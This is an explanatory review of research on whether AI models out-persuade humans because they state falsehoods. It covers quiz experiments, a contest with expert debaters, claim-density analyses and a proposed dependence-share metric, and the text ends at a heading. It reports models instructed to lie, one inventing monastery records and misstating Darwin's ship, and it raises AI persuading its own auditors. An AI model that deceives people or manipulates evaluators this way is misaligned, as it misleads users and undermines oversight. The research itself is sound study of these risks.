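# Whether AI's Persuasive Advantage over Humans Depends on Stating Falsehoods

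## What would it mean for AI persuasion to depend on falsehoods?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can hold a conversation and argue for a position when instructed to. To study how such conversations affect people's beliefs, researchers run experiments in which a volunteer rates how far they agree with a statement, chats with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rates the statement again.

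*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that AI systems changed minds more effectively than every group of people recruited for the research, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) found that the models and methods that persuaded best also tended to produce less accurate claims. Together, these findings raise the possibility that AI out-persuades people because it makes things up.

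Neither finding shows that AI's persuasive advantage depends on falsehoods. A model might beat a human because it writes faster or draws on more information, and its errors might accompany its persuasiveness without contributing to it. A newspaper that doubles its page count will probably sell more copies and print more mistakes, but the mistakes don't cause the extra sales. The 2025 study notes that its results fit inaccurate claims as a cause of persuasion and as a by-product of it equally well.

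### True claims and true conclusions

An argument contains factual claims, and it has a conclusion that those claims are there to support. Either can be true while the other is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, call the truth of each claim "local" and the truth of the conclusion "global". All four combinations turn up in ordinary life:

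| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **True claims** | A mechanic tells a driver that her brake pads are thinner than the manufacturer's minimum, so she should replace them. | A recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate tells her, correctly, that more than 100 people applied. She concludes that she has strong rivals. |
| **False claims** | A man tells his brother that each cigarette takes a year off his life, so he should stop smoking. | A seller says that a car's faulty transmission works perfectly, so the car is a good buy. |

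The recruiter example comes from Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017). *Artful Paltering* defines paltering as actively using truthful statements to create a false impression. It distinguishes this from lying by commission, where the statement itself is false, as with the car seller, and from lying by omission, where the deceiver says nothing. The recruiter would have lied by omission if the candidate had remarked that there must be many other qualified people and the recruiter had let the remark stand. A fact-checker would find nothing false in what the recruiter actually said. A language model can also palter by selecting which true facts to mention.

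The smoker's brother is the opposite case, which people tend to overlook. He supports sound advice with an absurd statistic. A listener who notices the false claim and therefore rejects the advice ends up worse off than one who never checked.

Some of the vocabulary in this field blurs the distinction between whether a conclusion is true and whether the statements supporting it are accurate. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had persuaders try to steer quiz takers to a particular answer. They call the persuasion "truthful" when the assigned answer is correct and "deceptive" when it is incorrect. But a persuader could invent facts to support a correct answer, or could argue for an incorrect answer without saying anything else false. Clearer names are "persuasion toward a true conclusion" and "persuasion toward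 a false conclusion", which leave the term "claim accuracy" for the individual statements.

For many of the topics in these experiments, researchers can measure only the accuracy of individual claims. A quiz question has a right answer, and most conspiracy theories are false, but researchers cannot look up whether Britain should adopt a particular policy. They can extract the factual claims from a conversation and check each one. In the 2025 study and in the conspiracy experiments, a language model with web access checked the claims and scored each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim in the 2025 study as accurate if it scored above 50, while Costello and colleagues counted a claim as explicitly false only if it scored below 40. A claim that scores 45 is therefore inaccurate by the first standard but not explicitly false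 by the second, so the shares of "false claims" in different papers are not exactly comparable.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

The persuasive effect of a conversation is the change in belief or attitude that it causes. Suppose a group's average agreement with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 40 before talking to a persuader and 55 afterward. The conversation may not have caused the whole 15-point rise, because people's answers to a repeated question can also change for other reasons, such as thinking about it more or guessing what the researcher hopes to see.

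Researchers use a control group to estimate how much participants' views would have changed without the persuasive conversation. They assign participants to the groups at random, which makes the groups alike on average at the start. If the group that has the conversation goes from 40 to 55 and the control group goes from 40 to 43, the conversation accounts for 12 of the 15 points. Researchers report such effects in percentage points (pp) and sometimes also in percentages, which can be confusing. For example, an increase in the effect from 8 pp to 10 pp is a gain of 2 pp, or 25%.

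The studies differ in their use of control groups. In their contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, so that any effect of simply chatting with a machine cancels out. Costello and colleagues had no such group and report the change in belief from before the conversation to after it. They left it out because earlier experiments with the same set-up had found essentially no change in belief among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the earlier result holds for new participants and new models.

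Liu and colleagues' quizzes use a different measure, answer compliance, which is the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader argued for. Compliance alone doesn't show how much the persuader changed people's answers. If 70% of people would pick the right answer with no help, a persuader who argues for it will get 70% compliance without influencing anyone, and one who argues for the wrong answer will start from 30%. The study therefore also had a group take the quiz alone.

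### Who the humans are

An AI's persuasive advantage is the difference between its effect and that of human persuaders on the same task, and it depends partly on how well the humans perform. Liu and colleagues point out that unmotivated people can make an AI look better than it is, so they paid their human persuaders for each success.

Hackenburg and colleagues took the idea much further, using four groups of people for comparison. The weakest group was online survey workers, who earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth. The next group was the best performers from a persuasion tournament with over a thousand entrants. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research, and most of them returned for a second round after coaching. The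 professional canvassers earned £140 an hour. Every group except the ordinary survey workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The claim that AI beats humans therefore means something quite different for each group.

Human persuaders make false claims too. When Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked both sides, some models were more accurate on average than the humans and others were far less accurate. The human benchmark in these experiments therefore includes people's ordinary errors. If an AI held to strict honesty is less persuasive than these humans, it is being compared with people who were not held to the same rule.

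### Three meanings of "depends"

The claim that AI's persuasive advantage depends on falsehoods could mean that AI needs falsehoods to have the advantage at all. On this reading, a model that made only true claims would be no more persuasive than a human, and perhaps less.

A weaker reading is that falsehoods add to the advantage. An invented statistic makes the model's argument more persuasive than any available true statement could, but the model would still be more persuasive than humans without it.

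The falsehoods could also be a by-product. Suppose that what persuades people is claim density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. A model pushed to make more claims will run out of accurate ones and start making inaccurate ones. Persuasiveness and error then rise together, even though the errors don't persuade anyone. In this case persuasion doesn't depend on falsehoods, but the correlation can be the same as in the other two cases.

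Telling these apart is hard, even with data from a well-run randomised experiment. Statisticians call this problem mediation, and they distinguish the part of an effect that passes through some intermediate step (the indirect effect) from the part that reaches the outcome by other routes (the direct effect). *Mediation Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2016), a guide for health researchers, describes a trial that randomly assigned patients to cognitive behavioural therapy. The therapy reduced depressive symptoms, but the patients who had it also took more antidepressants, so it might have worked only by getting people to take the drugs. The trial had not randomised who took antidepressants, and a standard regression on its data made them look harmful, almost certainly because the people taking them were in the worst circumstances.

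Persuasion experiments have the same gap. Researchers randomly assign participants to talk to an AI or a human, but they don't randomize how many false claims each participant hears. Claim density adds a further problem, because if participants hear more claims of every kind from an AI, the extra claims may change minds and will also include more false ones. This would violate one of the assumptions that VanderWeele lists for the standard methods, which is that the treatment doesn't affect any variable that influences both the intermediate step (here, false claims) and the outcome (persuasion).

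Researchers can avoid this problem by intervening on the claims themselves. They can give the same AI the same task with a truth constraint, an instruction or training method that requires it to persuade with accurate statements only, and measure how much of its advantage over humans remains.

### The dependence share

Three numbers are enough to put the result on a single scale. Let A be the persuasive effect of the unrestricted AI, A_h the effect of the same AI when it may use only true claims, and H the effect of the human persuaders, all on the same task. The dependence share is

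D = (A − A_h) / (A − H)

D is the share of the AI's lead over humans that it loses when it has to be accurate. The numerator is the drop in the AI's effect under that constraint, and the denominator is the human–AI gap. For example, if the effects were A = 12, A_h = 10 and H = 7 pp, the AI would lose 2 points of its 5-point lead, so D would be 2/5 = 0.4 and 60% of the lead would remain.

| A | A_h | H | D | Meaning |
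|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 | The constraint costs the AI nothing. |
| 12 | 10 | 7 | 0.4 | The AI keeps a smaller lead. |
| 12 | 7 | 7 | 1 | The AI and the humans tie. |
| 12 | 6 | 7 | 1.2 | The AI falls behind the humans. |

A negative value would mean that accuracy made the AI more persuasive. If all three effects are measured against the same control group, the choice of control does not matter, because the control group's result cancels in both subtractions.

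D is a way to organise evidence from different experiments, and no published study reports it. The most similar published measure is the "proportion eliminated" used in epidemiology. *Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy*, for example, uses it to estimate how much of the effect of past drug use on later treatment failure would disappear if drug resistance were removed. The calculation relies on a controlled direct effect, which, as *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains, holds the intermediate step at the same level for everyone, treated or untreated. For persuasion, that would mean restricting the humans to true claims as well as the AI. If that lowered the humans' effect from 7 points to 6, the AI's lead would fall from 5 points to 4, and the proportion eliminated would be 0.2, half the value of D. D restricts only the AI because the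 practical proposal is a rule for AI systems, which would not apply to human campaigners and salespeople.

More skilled human opponents raise D even when the AI is unchanged. With A = 12 and A_h = 10 as before, D is 0.2 if the human effect is 2 pp and 0.67 if it is 9 pp. D is also highly unstable when the AI's lead is very small, and it is undefined when there is no lead.

A more serious problem is that a truth constraint can change more than accuracy. The model may make fewer claims, hedge more, or decline to argue its side at all. Each change could lower A_h and raise D even if the falsehoods had persuaded nobody. A D near zero is also uninformative if the model ignored the instruction and kept making false claims. D should therefore be interpreted alongside the number of claims, their accuracy, and the attempt rate, which is the share of conversations in which the model argued for the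 side it was told to argue for.

The size of D matters most to evaluators, the people who judge an AI's output to rate it, approve it or give feedback for its training. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the worry that an AI system with its own aims could persuade the people who audit it. If D is 1 or more, evaluators have a good defence, because checking the claims and discarding the false ones leaves the AI no more persuasive than a human advocate. If D is well below 1, an evaluator can verify every sentence and still face an unusually persuasive argument, possibly for a false conclusion.

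## Do models beat paid human persuaders when they argue for the correct answer?

If models out-persuade people only by stating falsehoods, their lead should disappear when they argue for something true. Liu and colleagues had persuaders argue for the correct answer to some quiz questions and for the wrong answer to others. Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat human persuaders at both tasks, but its lead on correct answers was small, partly because most quiz takers would have got those questions right anyway.

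The claims in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) have become more cautious over time. The May 2025 version reported that Claude was more persuasive than people when arguing for both correct and incorrect answers, and concluded that AI was already more persuasive than humans with money at stake. The latest version adds a second model to the experiments, and "When" and "and Why" to the title. The main results for Claude haven't changed, but according to the new abstract, models become less persuasive over repeated interactions, and their persuasiveness depends on the model and on whether the assigned answer is correct.

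### How the quiz worked

Liu and colleagues ran the main experiment in February 2025 with 1,242 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned 354 to be persuaders and 888 to be quiz takers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude.

Each quiz had ten two-choice questions drawn from three sets of 18. Trivia questions asked whether a statement was true, and some of them had a catch, such as whether Ederle was the last name of the first man to swim the English Channel (Gertrude Ederle was a woman). "Illusion" questions paired the right answer with an invented one, such as Neil Armstrong and "Lassie Armstrong" for the first person on the moon. Forecasting questions asked about events two weeks away, such as whether the S&P 500 would close higher than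 on the day of the quiz.

For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for either the correct answer or the wrong one, so every quiz taker was likely to get both good and bad advice from the same partner. On trivia and illusion questions, the persuader saw the correct answer. The quiz taker knew only that the partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful. The pair had two to three minutes to chat about each question.

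Every participant earned £5. The 50 most persuasive humans earned another £10 each, and the most accurate quiz takers competed for similar bonuses. About one human persuader in seven could win a bonus, which gave them a reason to try. The bonus was still far smaller than the £1,000 top prize in the later contest with experts. The researchers also banned web searches and AI tools, so a human persuader might know that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* and still struggle to think of anything else to say about it.

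### Claude's lead in each direction

Quiz takers followed Claude's advice more often than human advice, both when it argued for the correct answer and when it argued for an incorrect one. The table shows how often they followed the advice (answer compliance), with a 95% confidence interval for each difference between Claude and humans (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data).

| Assigned answer | Claude | Humans | Difference in points |
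|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |
| Both combined | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people did much worse, though they still chose the right one more than half the time. AI and human persuaders changed the 70.2% figure as follows.

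| Persuader and assigned answer | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, correct answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Humans, correct answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude, wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Humans, wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Accuracy and compliance don't match exactly because of the forecasting questions. Nobody knew the answers to those yet, so the persuaders were shown the trend over the previous two weeks. Liu and colleagues treated the trend as the "correct" answer when they calculated compliance, but used the real outcome when they calculated accuracy. The trend was right for 14 of the 18 questions, so a quiz taker could follow well-meant advice on the other four and get the question wrong.

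Claude raised people's accuracy about one and a half times as much as the human persuaders did when arguing for correct answers, and lowered it almost twice as much when arguing for incorrect ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out over a whole quiz, so average accuracy was about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human, no better than working alone. People who chatted with Claude were nevertheless 78.9% confident in their answers on average, compared with 75.3% for those with a human partner and 66.5% for those with none.

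### Why the lead on wrong answers looks so much bigger

Persuaders had far less room to improve people's answers than to make them worse. People got 70.2% right on their own, so arguing for correct answers could add at most 29.8 points, while arguing for wrong ones could take away up to 70.2. Claude's lead was about three times as large when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 points) as when it argued for correct ones (3.5 points), but because of this difference in room, the gap doesn't show that its advantage is mainly a talent for deception. In an earlier draft, Liu and colleagues reported that 34% of Claude's quiz takers got a perfect score on the questions where it argued for the correct answer, so even a better persuader could not have raised their scores on those questions.

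A simple correction is to divide each change in accuracy by the largest change that was possible.

| Assigned answer | Room available | Claude's share of it | Humans' share of it | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29.8 points | 40.9% | 26.2% | 14.8% |
| Wrong | 70.2 points | 21.5% | 11.1% | 10.4% |

On this scale, Claude's lead is larger for correct answers. Dividing the compliance gaps of 3.5 and 10.3 points by the same amounts gives 12% and 15%, so there the wrong answers stay ahead, but only slightly. (The second calculation is rougher, because the 70.2% baseline measures accuracy rather than compliance.)

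The correction introduces its own bias, making persuasion toward wrong answers look weaker than it was. Someone who is certain that Orwell wrote *1984* won't switch to "Orchard" whatever the persuader writes, whereas someone who has never heard of the book may accept any suggestion. The correction divides by all 70.2 points, including some that were out of reach for any persuader.

Another way to compare the two directions is by the odds of compliance, which are the chance that a quiz taker follows the persuader divided by the chance that they don't. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises compliance from 50% to 60%, but from 90% only to about 93%, because few people are left to win over. A hypothetical persuader who multiplied the human persuaders' odds by exactly 1.5 in both directions would lead them by 4.4 points on correct answers and 9.7 points on wrong ones. Claude's actual leads of 3.5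 and 10.3 points are close to these, although the hypothetical persuader has no special skill at deception.

At a reviewer's suggestion, Liu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that compares odds in this way, using only the 42 questions that between 10% and 90% of people answered correctly on their own. The odds that people complied with Claude were 1.54 times the odds that they complied with a human when the persuader argued for the correct answer, and 1.64 times when the persuader argued for a wrong one. Claude's advantage was therefore about the same in both cases.

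The evidence for Claude's lead is still weaker on correct answers than on wrong ones. Before the experiment, the researchers had planned to repeat their comparison of average compliance without the very easy and very hard questions, which left the same 42. In this comparison, Claude's lead on correct answers fell from 3.5 to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113, meaning that if there were no true difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 11% of the time). Its lead on wrong answers barely changed, at 9.7 points.

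The two analyses of those 42 questions disagree, since the odds model found a clear lead on correct answers (p = 0.003). It makes fuller use of the data, because it includes every individual answer and adjusts for the difficulty of the questions each person drew. But the researchers added it later, and they had committed to the simpler comparison in advance. Leaving out the forecasting questions instead raises the lead on correct answers to 4.3 points (p = 0.002). Together, the results make it likely that Claude had a small but real lead when it argued for the correct answer.

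Removing the easy questions also reversed which of Claude's effects was larger. Across all 54 questions, Claude lowered accuracy more when it argued for the wrong answer than it raised accuracy when it argued for the correct one. On the 42 that remained, it raised accuracy by 15.3 points when it argued for the correct answer and lowered it by 10.9 points when it argued for the wrong one, both relative to people working alone.

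### A second model without its own human rivals

In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3, a 2024 Chinese model, on 559 new participants. They randomly assigned 374 to chat with the model and 185 to take the quiz alone. They also replaced the forecasting questions with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. Some of the conspiracies were real, such as tobacco companies hiding evidence that smoking kills, and others were not, such as the staging of the Apollo landings in a film studio.

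DeepSeek's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when it argued for wrong answers. The same ceiling applies here, so this result does not necessarily mean that models win by deceiving. Compliance on the trivia and illusion questions, which both experiments used, was as follows.

| Persuader | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.8% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% |
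| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 40.0% |

DeepSeek led the humans by 2.1 points on correct answers and 6.5 points on wrong ones. When these averages are converted to odds, its advantage is nearly the same for both, at 1.29 times for correct answers and 1.35 times for wrong ones. An advantage of a given size is harder to detect when nearly everyone already complies. Claude's odds advantages on the same questions were 1.80 and 1.69 times, so if anything it had a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer.

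The follow-up also had no human persuaders of its own, which is a more basic problem. The human figures come from the first experiment, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two. The new participants were about three years older on average, and they may have differed in ways that matter more, such as how much trivia they knew or how often they used chatbots. Such differences could easily produce a two-point gap. The same caution applies to the comparison between the models. Participants complied more with Claude overall, but the difference was not significant in either direction on its own.

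### What happened when people caught the model out

Claude's lead shrank as the quiz went on. In an earlier draft, Liu and colleagues estimated that Claude began about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost roughly one point with each question, which would leave a lead of about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders' results did not decline. A shorter quiz would therefore have given Claude an average lead larger than the 7.6 points reported.

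The latest version reports that the decline in compliance occurred only when the models argued for wrong answers. Once quiz takers had seen through one attempt to mislead them, they trusted the model less. Claude told one person that Darwin had sailed on HMS *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* was Captain Cook's ship, and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. Anyone who knew this was false would have had good reason to doubt Claude's next confident answer.

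General distrust doesn't explain the whole pattern. Quiz takers who had stopped listening to the model would have ignored its good advice too, but compliance with good advice did not decline over the quiz. Perhaps people kept accepting claims that sounded right and became more suspicious of claims that sounded odd, but the researchers did not test this directly.

The decline also did not seem to come from knowing that the partner was a machine. About half of the people with a human persuader wrongly thought they were talking to an AI, and they showed no significant decline in compliance with wrong answers either. Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models' style was responsible, though the groups in this comparison were small. They used a later Claude model to analyse the chats, and it counted an average of 5.3 repetitive features of wording or rhetoric per conversation for Claude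 3.5 Sonnet, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for humans.

The decline shows that falsehoods can work against a persuader, but only if the listener notices them. They were unusually easy to notice in the quiz, which had ten separate questions, many of them on familiar facts, and began with a warning that the partner might not be helpful. People have far fewer clues in a single conversation about an unfamiliar policy.

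### Did the models win by sounding certain?

The "Why" in the paper's new title refers to Liu and colleagues' hypothesis that people trust an adviser who expresses more conviction. They counted hedges such as "maybe" and "probably", boosters such as "very" and "really", and maximizers such as "completely" and "totally" in the chats. Human persuaders used hedges about 40% more often than the models did, while the models used far more maximizers. In a mediation analysis, the density of maximizers statistically accounted for at least some of the models' advantage.

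If this is right, the models' advantage has little to do with whether their claims are true. "It's definitely New Zealand" and "it's definitely the *Endeavour*" sound equally sure, although only one is correct. The hypothesis would also help explain the decline during the quiz, since advisers probably lose more credibility when they are wrong after sounding certain than after saying "I think".

The evidence that maximizers changed people's minds is thin. Nobody randomly assigned the persuaders' wording, so maximizers may only have accompanied whatever did change them, a mediation problem that VanderWeele describes. Claude's messages also differed from human messages in other ways, including length. In an earlier draft, Liu and colleagues reported that Claude's messages averaged 29 words and the humans' averaged 13, and the extra words may have contained useful information.

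The word lists are also a crude measure of conviction. The list of maximizers has only eight words, and none of the three lists includes "definitely", which both models use repeatedly in the example chats. The list of boosters includes "right" and "so", which often express no emphasis. In the later contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that these three markers did not account for AI's advantage.

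### Correct answers can still come with false claims

Claude's lead on correct answers is not strong evidence that AI can out-persuade humans without falsehoods, because its arguments for those answers may have been inaccurate. Liu and colleagues report no fact-check of individual claims, and nothing in the experiment required accuracy. They told Claude that the task was a role-playing game with a consenting partner and that it was fine to lie and give "non-factual information". This permission covered every question, including those where Claude argued for the correct answer. They also told it to pretend, if asked, that it was always guiding the partner toward the correct answer.

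The published example chats suggest Claude didn't need to lie on those questions. When one quiz taker had to identify Munch's famous painting, Claude described the distorted face and orange sky of *The Scream*, mentioned its sale for about 120 million at auction, and said the alternative, "The Ballet of the Swan", wasn't a real painting. All of this is correct. A human persuader on the same question wrote "I know him well", named *The Scream*, and could say only that the other painting was unfamiliar. In this pair of chats, Claude's advantage looks like better general knowledge.

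Other chats show that a model can argue for a false answer with either false or true claims. One false trivia statement was that Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany; his first name was Martin. Claude, arguing that the statement was true, invented monastery records of a "Brother Luther". DeepSeek, given the same task, wrote that the Reformation began in Germany and that Luther posted his 95 theses in Wittenberg. Those claims are textbook history, but they don't address whether Luther was his first name or his last. A fact-checker would easily catch Claude's invention but might find nothing to object to in DeepSeek's argument. A handful of hand-picked chats can't show how often either thing happened.

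The quiz was also an easy setting for persuasion, because people give up nothing by changing an answer about Australian geography and few have strong feelings about it. The researchers measured answers immediately and did not check whether any new beliefs lasted. Developers have also replaced both 2024 models several times since. A current model might know more and argue better, or might refuse to mislead people even in a game, so the size of these leads is weak evidence about today's systems.

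The experiment measured two terms of the dependence share, the AI's effect (A) and the human persuaders' effect (H), which were 12.2 and 7.8 points of accuracy on correct answers. It did not measure A_h, the AI's effect when restricted to true claims. Fact-checking the existing chats would show whether Claude still led in conversations where it had said nothing false, but those conversations might involve easier questions or more agreeable quiz takers. Estimating A_h properly would require a new group of quiz takers, randomly assigned to a model restricted to true claims.

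## Does the advantage over expert humans come from the number of claims or from their accuracy?

In the quiz, nobody checked whether Claude's arguments for the correct answer were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues did check both sides' individual claims in their contest between AI and expert persuaders. When they limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared. The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. These results suggest that AI out-persuades experts mainly by saying more, but they don't prove it, because the researchers never varied accuracy while keeping everything else the same.

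### The contest with experts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterward.

In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policy proposals, such as abolishing the two-child benefit cap or raising the state pension age, in text conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Software matched each participant at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral control chatbot, and participants were not told whether their partner was human. The debaters had chosen the proposals by voting for the ones they expected to argue most persuasively, which should have helped the humans.

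The AI persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. The AI persuaders therefore made many claims partly because of their instructions.

The table shows each human group's preparation, its persuasive effect, and the AI's lead over it. Effects and leads are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the leads.

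| Human persuaders | People | Hourly pay | Preparation | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of research, 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
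| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | The same, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The debaters included four world champions and had competed for almost nine years on average. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation. The bonus averaged between £8 and £10 and increased with their effect relative to the AI's.

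The researchers coached the debaters with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. Debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had changed the participant's mind, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. In a direct comparison, the gain from coaching was 1.0 pp, too small to distinguish from chance.

No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 pp, which was 4.0 pp less than the AI. The AI also outperformed humans on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups.

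In the first two experiments, people who talked to a human were more likely to drop out before giving a final rating, but the AI still led after a conservative correction for this. The leads in the table describe people's views right after the conversation, and the changes in attitude weakened over the following 5 to 10 months. Everyone also had to type, and professional canvassers may well do better when people can see or hear them, although Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research that found only a small benefit from video over text.

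### Holding the AI to a human's speed

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers added a constrained AI that had to match the debaters' reply length and response time, to find out how much these differences mattered.

Matching the speed was simple. The software held back each message for a random time that averaged about 92 seconds. Length was harder, because models follow instructions about word counts only loosely, and some kept writing too much while others wrote too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day to correct for its earlier errors:

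target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already collected. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 57 over the first half of its conversations, its target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring its overall average to 51.

With these limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5). Conversations with the two versions had almost the same number of turns, so conversation length doesn't explain the difference.

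Under the constraint, participants' ratings of how strong their partner's arguments were and how much they had learned also fell, each by about 11.8 points. Ratings of how well the partner understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by only about half as much, and participants found the constrained AI more human-like. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret this to mean that the constraint mostly removed information and left the AI's warmth alone. That seems plausible, although people who have just changed their minds will probably say the arguments were strong, whatever persuaded them.

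The test shows that the AI's advantage over coached debaters depended on some combination of length, speed and number of claims, but not which of them mattered, because all three changed together. A long message can explain a claim, connect it to the participant's objection and give an example without adding to the number of claims. An instant reply may also keep someone's attention better than one that takes a minute and a half.

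The debaters' claim counts suggest that the number of claims isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised their average by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to about 4.6. The constrained AI made 12 and only tied with them in persuasiveness.

| | Constrained AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per conversation | 12 | 4.6 |
| Words per message | 51 | 61 |
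| Turns per conversation | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Words per conversation | about 330 | about 290 |

The tie is surprising if persuasion depends only on the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues plot that number on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. Going from 37 claims to 12 reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 pp, or about 2.6 pp per halving. Going from 12 to the debaters' 4.6 is another 1.4 halvings, so by this rough calculation the constrained AI should have led the debaters by about 3.6 pp. The confidence interval rules out a lead that large.

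The constrained AI and the debaters tied in persuasiveness and wrote a similar number of words per conversation, so length may matter more than the number of claims. The debaters may also have chosen better claims or used each one more effectively. A single comparison isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

None of this tests whether the AI's advantage depends on falsehoods, because an AI that makes fewer claims also makes fewer false ones. If a fifth of its claims were false both with and without the constraint, it would have made about 2 false claims per conversation with the constraint, down from about 7 without it. The AI's lead would then have shrunk in the same way even if only the false claims were persuasive.

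### Counting the accurate claims

The accuracy of the claims gives more direct evidence. An automated system checked the claims on both sides. The researchers then compared the average number of claims in each experimental condition, such as a human group or an AI model, with that condition's average persuasive effect.

The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89), compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

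The evidence favours the number of claims, rather than their falsehood, as the explanation for the AI's advantage. If participants had responded only to true claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total did, but it didn't. If false claims were especially persuasive, they should have been more strongly associated with persuasion than true ones, and they weren't.

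The pattern also held separately among the humans (R² = 0.89) and among the AI variants (R² = 0.90). This makes it less likely that the number of claims is just a proxy for whether the persuader was an AI. But the human groups that made more claims may have been better persuaders in other ways. Debating champions, for example, know more facts than the average survey worker, but they have also spent years learning to answer objections.

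The difference between 0.89 and 0.75 is uncertain because both figures are based on averages from only 13 conditions. A standard calculation for 13 independent points gives a 95% range of about 0.67 to 0.97 for the figure based on all claims and about 0.36 to 0.92 for the one based on accurate claims. The difference could still be real even though these ranges overlap, since both figures come from the same conditions, but a few unusual models could have produced much of it.

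Errors by the fact-checking system could also have produced this result. Counting claims is easier than judging whether they are true. If the system marked some true claims as false and some false ones as true, its count of accurate claims would be less reliable than its count of all claims. The count of accurate claims would then predict persuasion less well, even if participants cared a great deal about the truth.

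Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the number of claims could explain the AI's lead over humans. They fitted a statistical model to the individual conversations, with the number of claims and whether the persuader was human as predictors. Once they accounted for the number of claims, the AI's lead essentially vanished. Leaving out the constrained AI, they estimated that a human would be 0.9 pp less persuasive than an AI that made the same number of claims, with a confidence interval from 3.0 pp less to 1.1 pp more.

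But this analysis compares humans and AIs that rarely made the same number of claims. If debaters made 3 to 5 claims in a typical conversation and the AI made 37, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve between them. The constrained AI helps fill that gap. When the researchers included it, the estimate changed direction, and humans came out 1.4 pp more persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims (−0.1 to 3.0). The difference wasn't quite statistically significant, but it agrees with the surprising tie between the AI making 12 claims and humans making 4.6.

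Words that signal conviction, which had statistically accounted for part of the models' advantage in the quiz, did not explain the AI's advantage here.

### What accuracy means for a persuader that says more

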